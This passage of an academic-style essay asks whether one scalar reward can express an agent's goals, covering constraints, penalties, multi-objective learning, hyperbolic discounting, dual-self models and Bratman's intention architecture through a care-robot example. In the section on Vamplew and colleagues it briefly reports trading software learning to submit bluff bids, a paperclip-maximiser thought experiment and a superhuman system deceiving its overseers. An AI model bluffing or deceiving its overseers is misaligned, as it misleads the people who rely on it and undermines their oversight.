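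The reply shows that a single reward can express the limit, since one number can now guide the agent at each step. But the design still needs a regulator. Unlike the flag for a promise, which only recorded that something had happened, λ follows a rule that compares behaviour with a threshold and raises the penalty for violations until they stop. Treating λ as part of the state places that rule in the agent's environment, but someone still has to build it.

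### Strict priorities and large penalties

A designer who dislikes budgets may prefer a strict priority, called a lexicographic ordering. The robot first compares two policies on battery safety, and compares their ratings only if they tie.

Such an ordering violates continuity, one of the axioms behind any expected-utility representation. Let *A* be a safe afternoon with a good rating, *B* a safe afternoon with a poor one, and *C* an afternoon on which the battery goes flat. Continuity requires some mixture of *A* and *C* to be exactly as good as *B*. But any chance of *C*, however small, makes the mixture worse than *B*, and with no chance of *C* the mixture is just *A*, which is better than *B*.

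In a given finite MDP, however, a weighted sum can still have the same best policy. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero gap δ between any two of them in battery safety and a largest gap *D* in ratings. If the weight *w* on safety is greater than *D*/δ, no gain in ratings can make up for a loss of safety. Suppose that another chapter earns 4 and adds a probability *q* of a flat battery. The weight must then exceed 4/*q*, which is 40 if *q* is 0.1 and 4,000 if *q* is 0.001. A weight that works in one block of flats may be too small in another, so the designer must know something about the environment to choose the weight.

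The same reasoning shows when a finite penalty can enforce "never". Suppose the robot receives −*M* each time it breaks the rule. Some policy must avoid violations altogether, or the penalty can only make them rarer. For each unsafe policy, we divide the extra reward it earns over the best safe policy by its expected number of violations, discounted in the same way as the reward. If this ratio has an upper bound across all unsafe policies, any *M* above that bound enforces the rule. Such a bound always exists in a finite MDP.

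When choices vary continuously, there may be no penalty large enough to rule out all risk. Suppose the robot can read for any fraction *x* of an hour, which earns it a reward of *x* and flattens the battery with probability *x*². If a flat battery carries a penalty of *M*, the robot maximises *x* − *Mx*² by choosing *x* = 1/(2*M*). However large the penalty, it still reads for a little while and takes a small risk. If the probability were 0.1*x* instead, any penalty above 10 would stop it from reading at all.

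### Matching the best policy or the whole ranking

A reward that makes the right policy optimal may not be enough if the agent never finds that policy. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones a learning algorithm might produce. They prove that if any Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can too. Outside a few degenerate cases, no Markov reward can reproduce strict priorities among several rewards, or the rule "first reach the threshold on one reward, then maximise the other".

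The weight of 4,000 shows how this can happen. Suppose one imperfect policy has a risk of a flat battery 0.0001 lower than another's, and a rating 1 lower. Under a strict priority, the safer policy ranks higher, but in the weighted sum its safety gain counts for only 0.4, so the riskier policy wins. Whether this matters in practice depends on which policies the learner compares during training. The full ranking is a demanding standard, and Skalse and Abate agree that the weaker standard is easy to meet for any single deterministic policy.

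They also discuss limits on what the agent could do, rather than what it does, such as an instruction always to be able to return to the starting state. The care robot's designer might require that it always be able to get back to its charger. For any one known environment, some reward ranks behaviors correctly, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the requirement is empty. To write the reward, the designer would have to list every state from which the robot can get back, and she may be using a learning agent because she does not know which states those are.

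Several rewards, each with a threshold, can express requirements that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) revisits the environment with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Suppose the first action gives 0 on both rewards, and the second gives 1 on one reward and −1 on the other. With γ = 0.9, always taking the second action gives totals of 10 and −10, while never taking it gives 0 and 0. Requiring totals of at least 2 and −8 excludes both policies and admits the two acceptable ones, whose totals lie in between.

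Miura proves that thresholds on rewards can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The designer needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy. This works because, if we plot each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, every deterministic policy is a corner of the resulting shape, and a flat surface can always cut off a corner.

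Policies that randomise need not be corners, which makes thresholds a poor substitute for memory. In the earlier example, the robot agrees or declines at four, then goes or stays at five without being able to observe its first choice. If it tosses a coin both times, it makes each of these four choices half the time. An even mixture of the two acceptable policies, "agree and go" and "decline and stay", does the same. Any threshold that both acceptable policies meet must therefore also admit the coin-tossing policy, which breaks a promise on a quarter of all afternoons.

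### The broader case against one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues use results of this kind to argue against Silver and colleagues' hypothesis that reward is enough. They point out that a single number cannot represent strict priorities, and that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on ratings and battery safety. If the weights add up to 1, the middle policy always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no weighting selects the compromise.

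A defender can answer that choosing between the two extremes by coin toss gives an average of (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both counts. That is enough if only averages matter, but it will not satisfy a user who gets no attention on half of his days.

Learning algorithms run into the same difficulty. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested weighted sums of objectives in a game where a submarine looks for treasure and the more valuable treasures lie farther away. They trained agents with eleven weightings and also tried a non-linear way of combining the objectives. In this game and a second test environment, both methods tended to favour some trade-offs over others and often lost good solutions they had found during learning.

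Vamplew and colleagues also argue from safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles, which might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They also give a more ordinary example, in which software that trades a household's solar power learns to submit bluff bids because these cut its costs.

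They propose instead keeping the objectives separate, learning policies for many different trade-offs, and letting people choose a policy and change their choice later. An agent built this way can report which objective it sacrificed. It could also recognise a trade-off it has never encountered, such as one created by a parrot loose in an automated factory, and shut down or ask a person what to do.

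Silver and colleagues, as *Scalar reward is not enough* quotes them, reply that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They add that methods for special cases seldom generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues respond that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. Silver and colleagues also argue that an agent with one reward could in theory develop the ability to balance several objectives by itself. Vamplew and colleagues object that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure, so designing the ability in is more practical.

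The reply about risk depends on what information the reward can use. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse utilities of an existing reward for every possible course of events. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, so the state would have to include that total. As with promises, this result limits Markov rewards but does not refute the hypothesis that reward is enough.

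The safety argument is mainly about designers' mistakes, and it is partly convincing on that point. A designer can more easily say how often she will tolerate a flat battery than how many rating points to deduct for one. But a list of objectives protects only what is on it. If nobody includes honesty, the trading software will bluff however many rewards it has. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superhuman system might deceive the people who oversee it.

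Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of language models in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. In a weighted sum, a high score for usefulness can hide a severe violation, so they call for strict priorities or constraints where safety has to come first. In their pilot test of four models on 91 difficult prompts, only 13.7 per cent of responses handled the conflict or uncertainty as they wanted, for instance by asking whether the user had authorisation. The test did not compare models trained with one reward to models trained with several, so it does not show that scalar reward caused the poor results.

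### Drives as minimal criteria

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that many ordinary drives are limits, which matters if limits are hard to express as rewards. They accept that having several drives does not by itself rule out a single reward, because a fixed formula can combine the drives and the state can record anything that changes their weights. Their argument rests on the form of a drive. Temperature, acidity and salt balance have lethal limits, so an animal has to keep each within bounds and gains little by maximising any of them.

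An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget is an example of a constrained MDP. Such a goal can violate independence as well as continuity, and the two-state example shows how. Always staying is better than always moving, because always moving breaks the limit. If the agent instead has a two-thirds chance of staying whatever it chooses, its choice counts only in the remaining third. Choosing to move then meets the limit exactly and earns 0.5, while choosing to stay earns 0.25. Mixing the same safe option into both choices has reversed the preference, which cannot happen when the agent ranks choices by the expected total of a single reward.

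Animals die if they cross certain limits, but this alone does not show that they have risk budgets. A dead animal collects no more reward, so an animal that maximises its total lifetime reward already has a strong reason to avoid death. It will also take larger risks when it is starving, because waiting has become dangerous too. An animal with a fixed risk budget would not do this unless something else changed the budget. Telling the two accounts apart would require measuring how much risk animals accept as the food supply varies.

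### Multipliers in a driving experiment

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) tested self-adjusting penalties on large models in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They added a multiplier for each limit to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score better than the rest.

Their first test was a small grid world with lava tiles and a battery. Stepping on lava and letting the battery fall below 10 per cent both counted as violations, each with a threshold rate of 1 per cent. As the multipliers adjusted, the violation rates rose towards the threshold because the agent was using the violations it was allowed, as the theory predicts.

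They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan driving routes. It had to follow each of three rules in 99 per cent of scenes: cause no collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. Within those limits, it maximised a mixture of progress, comfort and similar measures. The benchmark scores each scene from 0 to 1 and gives 0 if the car breaks one of these rules or runs a red light.

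| Training | Score, real scenes | Stayed on drivable area, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none beyond imitation of examples | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.444 |
| equal fixed weights | 0.445 | 62.5% | 0.347 |
| best result with tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.385 |
| benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.381 |
| constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 89.1% | 0.536 |

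PPO-Lagrangian, an older method that also uses multipliers, did slightly better on the synthetic scenes, which test whether the car can recover from a bad position. Both methods with multipliers clearly beat the fixed weights. But Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so trying more sets might have narrowed the gap.

The results also depended on how the multipliers entered the calculation. GRPO divides each group's scores by their spread. If the designer adds up the rewards before this step, raising one multiplier also changes the effective weight of the other rewards. Constrained GRPO avoids this by rescaling each signal separately before combining them. When the rewards were added first, the score fell to 0.743 on real scenes and 0.436 on synthetic ones.

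The run that used the benchmark score as its reward tells us the most about what an agent needs. That reward contains the limits exactly as the benchmark applies them, so a single number could express the goal. Yet the model scored lower after this training than before it. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the reward falling to zero after any violation, which leaves the model with little to learn from. The multipliers helped because they turned the same limits into penalties that changed gradually during training. They did not guarantee compliance, since the car still left the drivable area in about 7 per cent of the real scenes, and the finished model contains no multiplier that could respond to a violation.

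## Where does temptation come from, and does resisting it take a second self?

The care robot has so far ranked outcomes the same way at every moment, but people often don't. Someone might decide on Monday to save a bonus, then spend it on Friday without having learned anything new. The plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out, which economists call time inconsistency. Whether an agent is time-inconsistent depends on how it discounts future rewards.

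### Why a ranking reverses

Suppose an agent can have 10 on a certain day or 20 two days later. With a fixed discount factor γ per day, a reward of *A* that is *D* days away is worth *A*γ^*D*. When the 10 is *D* days away, the ratio of the later reward's value to the earlier one's is

20γ^(*D* + 2) / 10γ^*D* = 2γ²,

which does not depend on *D*. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.62 times as much as the earlier one, both on the day itself (16.2 against 10) and ten days before (5.65 against 3.49). With γ = 0.5, it is always worth half as much, so the agent plans to take the 10 and takes it. The patient agent's ranking never changes, so it needs nothing to hold it to the wait. The impatient agent never planned to wait.

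Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced time inconsistency to non-exponential discounting. If the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that never reverses a ranking of rewards as time passes. Strotz advised people who foresee a reversal to choose the best plan they will actually carry out.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie designed the first laboratory demonstrations of a particular alternative, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward is worth

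*A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay. With *k* = 1 per day, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Time until the smaller reward | Value of 10 | Value of 20, two days later |
|---|---|---|
| ten days | 0.91 | 1.54 |
| one day | 5 | 5 |
| none | 10 | 6.67 |

The agent plans to wait until the day before, when the two are level, and then takes the 10.

Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, cites experiments across species whose results fit a hyperbolic discount curve. The evidence for adult humans is more mixed, since about half of them make financial choices that an exponential curve fits better. Ainslie thinks these people began as hyperbolic discounters and learned to compensate. That is hard to check, because someone who had always discounted exponentially would make the same choices.

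Other psychologists attribute temptation to appetite. They think a reward has a "hot" part, which counts for a lot only when the reward is close, and a "cool" part, which fades slowly as the delay grows. Ainslie accepts that arousal makes people more impulsive but doubts that it explains every reversal of preference, since people also put off dull paperwork and reverse their choices between sums of money that are months away.

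### Binding oneself in advance

Ten days ahead, the agent in the table values the 10 at 0.91 and the 20 at 1.54, but expects to end up with the 10. It would therefore give up as much as 0.63 to have the smaller reward removed. Some pigeons did something similar in experiments from the 1970s. They took the smaller, sooner reward when they had the choice, but would disable that option beforehand, and did so more often when the choice was further off.

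Making a reinforcement learner precommit is surprisingly difficult. In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) gave simulated agents a task with two routes. One led to a choice between a small early reward and a large late one, and the other led only to the large one. Both routes took equally long.

Suppose the agent learns a single value for each situation. If it usually prefers the small reward once it gets the choice, it learns a higher value for the place with the choice than for the place without one. At the start, it discounts both values over the same delay. If discounting doesn't change their order, the agent goes to the place with the choice and never binds itself. Kurth-Nelson and Redish found this result in three existing models designed to discount hyperbolically.

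Their own model runs many small learners side by side. All of them receive the same rewards, and each discounts exponentially, but with a different γ. To act, the agent averages their values. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward *D* steps away is

∫₀¹ γ^*D* dγ = 1/(1 + *D*),

which is the hyperbola with *k* = 1.

An example with two learners shows why this agent can bind itself. If one has γ = 0.1 and the other has γ = 0.9, then on the day the 10 is available, the 20 is worth 0.2 to the first and 16.2 to the second. The average is 8.2, so the agent takes the 10. Ten days earlier, both rewards are worth almost nothing to the first learner, while the second values the 10 at 3.49 and the 20 at 5.65. The averages are 1.74 and 2.82, so the agent prefers to wait for the 20 and will shut off the 10 if it can. The agent's preference changes even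 though neither learner's ranking does, because the impatient learner has almost no influence on the average when both rewards are far off.

The main simulation used 1,000 learners and offered a reward of 10 after one step or a reward of 50 after 50 steps. The agent could bind itself 100 steps before the choice. It chose the small reward 5.2 times as often as the large one, but it bound itself 2.3 times as often as it left the choice open.

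The agent has faced the choice many times, and the values it has learned already reflect how often it gives in, so it doesn't need to imagine its lapse to foresee it. Because it relies on that experience, it would not know to bind itself in a new situation, whereas a person who knows he gives in easily might do so before his first visit to a casino.

The model makes some odd predictions. Steeper discounters accepted the offer to bind more readily when it came 100 steps ahead, but less readily when it came five steps ahead. At 100 steps, they hardly distinguished the two delays and went by the size of the reward. Precommitment was also fragile. In one test, reducing the number of learners from 1,000 to 100 eliminated it, although the average discount curve barely changed. Raising the most patient learner's γ from 0.99 to 0.999 restored it. Kurth-Nelson and Redish knew of no behavioural tests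 of these predictions.

A system of many learners may not be the only design that can precommit. *Discounting of reward sequences* reports that one of the three failed models does precommit after a small change, which makes a quantity that represented the total reward in a trial represent the reward still to come. This claim rests on unpublished simulations, so it is weaker evidence than the original result.

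The small learners are not second selves in any useful sense, because they all pursue the same rewards, none can overrule another, and the rule for averaging them never changes. But Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, also consider another source of preference reversals, in which a system that plans ahead competes with an automatic pull towards immediate rewards. The planning system would then be binding something other than itself. An observer who saw only the binding could not easily tell whether the agent was restraining itself or a separate system within it.

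### Treating today's choice as a precedent

Precommitment needs a lock of some kind, and often there isn't one. Ainslie's main proposal is that people resist by treating the present choice as a test case for later ones. Suppose the choice between 10 now and 20 in two days comes up every Monday. Taken alone, each Monday's choice favours the 10 when it arrives. If the agent has to choose the same way on a whole series of Mondays, beginning today, the totals are:

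| Number of Mondays | Always take 10 | Always wait for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 13 | 14.14 | 14.07 |
| 14 | 14.25 | 14.29 |

When the agent bundles fourteen choices, waiting has the higher total value. Waiting today still means a loss of 3.33, but each later Monday adds a small gain, because the agent prefers the reward of 20 when both rewards are far off. Bundling doesn't change an exponential discounter's choice, because its values for both rewards shrink by the same factor for each week of added delay.

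A third plan, taking the 10 today and waiting on the other thirteen Mondays, beats both of these with a total of 17.62. But next Monday the agent will have the same reason to make another exception, so something has to prevent it from treating the current Monday as separate from the rest.

Ainslie explains self-restraint by self-prediction. A person who gives in today has reason to expect she will give in next week, so she loses some confidence that she will get the later rewards. He compares the same person in successive weeks to the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do worse if cheating becomes the rule.

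Suppose giving in today raises the chance that she will give in on each later Monday by *q*. Over fourteen weeks, giving in on every later Monday would lose her 3.37 in today's values, while giving in today gains her 3.33, so the expected later loss outweighs the gain only if *q* is above 0.99. Hardly anyone's later choices depend that closely on one Monday. If she looks ahead over fifty-two Mondays, the later loss rises to 5.22, and a *q* of about 0.64 is enough. Precedent is therefore a stronger reason to resist for someone who sees a long series of later choices at stake.

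This explains why people draw clear lines. The rule "no cigarettes except on my birthday" preserves the precedent, but "no cigarettes unless I've had a hard day" allows too many exceptions to do so. It also explains why a rule can do harm. In one of Ainslie's examples, a student who fails to speak up in class may conclude that she "can't talk in class" and stop trying, to keep another failure from damaging her confidence elsewhere.

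Ainslie supports the account with a thought experiment from his colleague John Monterosso. A smoker who wants to quit is craving a cigarette when an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse this one. She also has no reason to refuse it if the angel says she will never smoke again after today. Ainslie concludes that abstaining matters as a precedent and not because of any physical effect on later choices, but the example doesn't establish this, because fixing her future removes every influence of today's cigarette on tomorrow's smoking, including a chemical one. It shows only that her reason to abstain depends on her later choices being open. That could be because smoking now sets a precedent or because it strengthens the craving. Laboratory tests of bundling give some direct support, though Ainslie says the results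 were not dramatic.

An agent that bargains in this way needs a record of what it did on earlier Mondays to predict what it will do on later ones. The record can be part of the state, like the robot's flag. Nothing in the agent overrides its valuation, because the valuation already favours waiting when the later Mondays are at stake.

### Refusing to look

A person with no lock and no convincing precedent can still keep her attention away from the temptation or dampen her appetite for it, so that she never makes the comparison that would change her mind. Ainslie calls this suppression and compares it to a chairman's power to put off a vote. Ordinary actions need a little of it too, since someone who has decided to jump over a puddle must not reconsider in mid-air.

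Suppression has to begin early. On the day itself, the 10 is worth 3.33 more than waiting, so an agent that weighed its options then would not choose to suppress anything, even if it lost nothing by doing so. Two days before, waiting is worth 4 and the 10 is worth 3.33, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.67 to keep its attention elsewhere until the moment has passed. If it considers the choice on the day, it takes the 10. Ainslie therefore thinks that suppression is unstable over long periods unless resolve, his name for the bargaining with precedents, keeps supplying a motive for it. He adds that valuations are noisy, so the person may briefly value the later reward more and get another chance to look away.

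He also separates two things that other writers call effort. One is the 3.33, which measures the size of the temptation. The other is the strain of using the method itself, and he uses "effort" only for this. He thinks suppression is tiring because monitoring one's attention leaves less room for more enjoyable thoughts. He rejects the older idea that willpower uses up a special resource, partly because people who only expect a demanding task show the same drop in self-control as people who have done one.

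Suppression is the only one of Ainslie's three remedies that clearly fits the definition of a regulating component, since it holds back an option that the agent's current valuation would favour. But it has no aims of its own. The agent starts it when the expected reward makes it worthwhile, so it is more like a tool the agent uses than a second self.

### Objections to Ainslie

Ainslie (2021), in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, notes that none of the twenty-six commentators on his article seemed to dispute hyperbolic discounting, though some thought other models would predict the same behaviour, including models that treat delay as a form of risk.

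Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, argues that Ainslie gives delay too much weight. Animals rarely face choices that differ only in when they get to eat, and people learn to turn uncertainty into risks they can calculate.

Risk can produce the same curve. Suppose that the 10 and the 20 might be withdrawn on any day, and that the agent knows nothing about an offer's daily chance of surviving, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable. The chance that an offer lasts *D* days is then 1/(1 + *D*), by the same integral as before, and ten days ahead the rewards are again worth 0.91 and 1.54. If both offers are still open ten days later, the agent has learned that such offers tend to last. It should now give the 20 a chance of 11/13 of surviving two more days, which makes waiting worth 16.9, so it waits. An agent that learns this way has a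 hyperbolic curve but isn't tempted to take the 10. Risk can therefore explain the reversal only if people ignore what they learned over the ten days.

Janet Metcalfe and Jake Jacobs, who defend the theory of hot and cool systems, argue that resolve depends on being able to imagine one's future self, and that stress impairs this ability along with memory for past events. If they are right, the bargaining Ainslie describes should break down in people under severe stress. This would qualify his account without replacing it, because the cool system would supply the predictions that the bargaining uses. *It will be worth it, in the end* similarly criticizes hyperbolic models in general for assuming that people can picture future rewards without effort, which is harder when they have to picture many future occasions.

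Zita Mayer and Alexandra Freund point out that many temptations are also good for us in the long run. A student who planned to spend a sunny afternoon in the library could do volunteer gardening instead, which is more fun and serves another of her goals. She can use her rule about helping the community as an excuse for breaking her rule about studying. Mayer and Freund suggest that people cope by setting one goal aside for a while. Ainslie allows for such cases when he says that resolve becomes hard work whenever an exception is believable, but he says less about what to do when two good rules conflict.

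Researchers also disagree about whether resolve can be effortless. Ainslie says it can be when the person is certain of keeping to it, and he cites Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and report no urge to smoke then. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, deny this. The disagreement is partly over words, because someone who shares their view could say that these smokers abstain out of habit rather than resolve.

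Of the objections, Bermúdez's in *Willpower needs tactical skill* comes closest to asking for another component. Ainslie describes several ways to resist temptation, and Bermúdez asks how people pick the right one. He proposes a skill that detects when willpower is needed, selects a tactic and monitors how it is going. Ainslie's article partly answers this by saying that people choose a method of control as they choose anything else, by weighing its expected value against its drawbacks. That explains the motive, but not how a person notices on Saturday that Monday will be a problem, which she must do in time for suppression to work. A reward maximiser could presumably learn to notice, so the skill need not have aims of its own, but it would still be one more thing for the agent to learn.

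### Planners and doers

Some economists model a second self explicitly. Thaler and Shefrin (1981) divide a person into one planner, who persists through time, and a series of doers, each of whom exists for a moment and cares only about that moment. The planner can influence the doers through rules, rewards and punishments, but these have drawbacks. Thaler and Shefrin claim only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences.

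*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) uses a similar division, in which a patient long-run self incurs a cost to change what a short-run self wants before the short-run self acts. In the basic version, the outcome is the same as if a single agent maximised its long-run utility minus the cost of control, so the second self makes the model easier to follow but isn't needed to calculate the outcome. Ainslie objects that such models equate the cost of control with the size of the temptation, and so leave out the cost of the method used to resist it.

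Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) start instead with a single preference over menus, which are sets of options from which the person will choose later. Suppose a woman books a table in the morning and eats in the evening. One café serves only soup, one serves only cake, and one serves both. An ordinary maximiser would like the café that serves both at least as much as either of the others, since she can ignore what she does not want. Someone who fears temptation may prefer the café that serves only soup.

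Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the preference over menus is complete, transitive and continuous, and that it satisfies independence. They add an axiom called set betweenness: if menu *A* is at least as good as menu *B*, the menu that combines them is no better than *A* and no worse than *B*. A preference meets these conditions if and only if there are two continuous linear functions, *u* and *v*, such that the value of a menu is

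*U*(*A*) = max over *x* in *A* of [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max over *y* in *A* of *v*(*y*).

Here *u* ranks the options as she would if she could commit herself in the morning, and *v* measures how tempting each one is in the evening. Let *u* be 10 for soup and 4 for cake, and let *v* be 0 for soup and 2 for cake. The café with only soup is worth 10, and the one with only cake is worth 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. In the café with both, *u* + *v* is 10 for soup and 6 for cake, so she eats soup, but the café is worth only 10 − 2 = 8 because she has to resist the cake. If *v* were 7 for cake, she would eat the cake, and the café with both would be worth 4, the same as the one with only cake.

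Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, say that in finite settings their approach covers all the behaviour that time-inconsistent models generate and, unlike those models, allows for self-control. The agent in their model is consistent because in the morning she already takes into account how the evening's temptation will affect her.

A scalar reward can express this preference if the state records the menu. The designer assigns a reward of 10 to soup where there is no cake, 8 to soup where there is cake, and 4 to cake anywhere. An ordinary maximiser then books the café with only soup, and if someone takes it to the café with both, it eats the soup. The reward is unusual only in that it depends on an option the agent did not take. Studer and colleagues found some support for a similar idea in people. A model in which an easy reward weakens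 the motive to work for a harder one fitted their participants' decisions to bind themselves better than a model in which people guard against lapses.

### How far the models agree

Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, show that a struggle between two selves can produce exactly the same ranking of menus. In their model, the doer cares only about *v* and the planner about *u* + *v*. In the evening, each uses some resource, such as mental energy, to get its way, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total used.

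In the café with both dishes, the planner gains 10 − 6 = 4 if the woman eats soup, and the doer gains 2 if she eats cake. At the game's equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its spending alone, the planner spends 8/9 and the doer 4/9. She therefore eats soup with probability 2/3 and cake with probability 1/3. In the morning she judges this prospect by *u* alone, which gives

(2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 4) = 8.

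Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives the same value for this menu, and Bénabou and Pycia prove that the two values always match. The loss of 2 represents the effort of successful restraint in Gul and Pesendorfer's model and the risk of yielding to temptation in Bénabou and Pycia's.

They also let the doer's spending count for more when a cue makes the temptation more vivid. If the smell of baking doubles the effect of that spending, the odds of eating cake rise from 1:2 to 1:1, and the menu is worth 7. The single preference can match this if *v* for cake rises from 2 to 3.

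The morning's bookings therefore cannot show whether people have a second self. Someone who prefers the café with only soup may expect to resist the cake with effort, or may expect to eat it one evening in three. This undermines any argument that infers a divided mind directly from a desire for precommitment. It doesn't prove that the mind is unified either, because Gul and Pesendorfer's single preference still needs two functions to represent it. In the evening, one function describes what the woman is tempted to do, and the sum of the two determines what she does.

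The two models differ, though, on what she eats at dinner. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that she then maximises *u* + *v*, so she eats soup every time, whereas in Bénabou and Pycia's version she eats cake on a third of her visits. An experimenter who observed her choices in the café could in principle distinguish the two models, but occasional lapses would not be enough, because a woman with a single preference would also give in on some evenings if the temptation varied in strength.

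The match also depends on leaving the resources that the planner and doer spend out of the morning self's valuation, as Bénabou and Pycia do. In the example, these resources come to 4/3. If the woman subtracted them when she booked, the café with both would be worth less than 8 to her. Bénabou and Pycia's proof also covers only two periods, a morning and an evening. They conjecture, but do not prove, that it extends to longer sequences, such as a run of Mondays on which each choice can serve as a precedent for the next.

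## Must an agent store its intentions and protect them from reconsideration?

An agent whose preferences never reverse can have a good reason not to reconsider a decision, because reconsidering takes time. Suppose the care robot sets off with the medicine at ten to five on an eight-minute trip, which leaves two minutes to spare. The user keeps calling out for another chapter, and each time the robot stops for forty seconds to work out again what it should do. Three calls use up the spare time and a fourth makes the medicine late, even though the robot concludes every time that it should deliver it.

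Bratman's theory of intention, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), is based on the limited time agents have to think. He argues that they need to settle some matters in advance and then leave them settled. If he is right, intentions have a function that desires and beliefs don't, and a designer may have to provide for them separately.

### What an intention does

Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* describes how our existing plans shape our later thinking. Once the robot intends to deliver the medicine at five, the question of what to do at five is settled. The robot now has to work out how to reach the third floor and keep enough charge to get there. The intention also rules out conflicting plans, such as reading aloud until quarter past.

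Desires don't reliably do any of this. The robot could want both to deliver and to keep reading without looking for the means to do either, and whenever it reconsidered, it could act on whichever desire was stronger at the time. Beliefs don't do it either. The robot may believe that its wheels will mark the corridor carpet on the way, but if the caretaker rolls up the carpet, the robot need not look for another one to mark.

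An intention might differ from any single desire or belief and still be a combination of several. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, attributes this reply to Velleman and Ridge but thinks it matters little to a designer. Cariani argues that if intentions and mere desires play different roles in an agent, that is reason enough to give intentions their own place in the design, whatever they consist of. I think this is good engineering advice. But Bratman's list of roles can't by itself show that intentions need a separate part, because a combination of existing parts might play the same roles.

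### Plans for an agent with little time

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. They started from the observation that decision theorists took an agent's options as given and asked how to weigh them, while AI planning researchers wrote programs that searched for steps towards a given goal, usually assuming that the world would not change in the meantime. A real agent has to weigh options and find steps while the world keeps changing, and the longer it deliberates, the more likely its assumptions are to be out of date.

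Plans save time only if the agent doesn't keep reconsidering them, so they have to be fairly stable. They also have to be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, because otherwise they couldn't rule out any options. But the agent can't foresee everything, so detailed plans for the distant future are often wasted effort. The agent does better to settle on a goal and choose the means later.

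A more detailed plan can conflict with more of the robot's other plans. If the stairs take the robot fifteen minutes and the lift takes eight, a plan to charge until 4:50 conflicts with a plan to deliver by five using the stairs, but not with a plan that leaves the route open. The robot can wait to choose a route until it knows whether the lift is working, but it must choose eventually, because a plan without the necessary steps will fail.

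### The architecture, step by step

The design by Bratman and colleagues later became known as IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It was an early belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which stores an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. IRMA adds a library of recipes, which are methods the agent knows but has not necessarily adopted as plans.

Suppose that at ten to five the robot intends to deliver the medicine but has not chosen a route, and the user asks for another chapter. The robot would then reason as follows:

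1. *Finding means.* The means-end reasoner takes the partial plan "medicine, third floor, five o'clock" and proposes the lift and the stairs.
2. *Noticing opportunities.* The opportunity analyser looks for changes in the surroundings that suggest new options. It picks up the user's request and proposes reading.
3. *Checking compatibility.* The compatibility filter compares each proposal with the robot's existing plans. The lift passes. The stairs fail because they would make the robot late, and reading fails because it overlaps with the trip.
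4. *Checking for exceptions.* The filter override runs at the same time and contains conditions that justify another look, such as a cancelled order or a fall. A request for a chapter meets none of them, so the robot drops the proposal without weighing it. If the user had fallen, helping him would also conflict with the delivery, but the override would pass it on.
5. *Deliberating.* The robot weighs whatever proposals remain. After a fall, it would compare helping the user with delivering the medicine, and it might still decide to deliver.
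6. *Storing the result.* "Take the lift" becomes a new intention within the plan and limits what the robot considers next.

The filter and its override together form a regulating component because they hold back an option that a current drive would lead the robot to choose. They do this by keeping the robot from comparing the option's rating with anything, without evaluating the drive or lowering a good rating.

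The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a computer can do quickly for many kinds of plan. They accept that such a simple filter will make mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let through options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged" and block options that are compatible with them.

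### Caution and boldness

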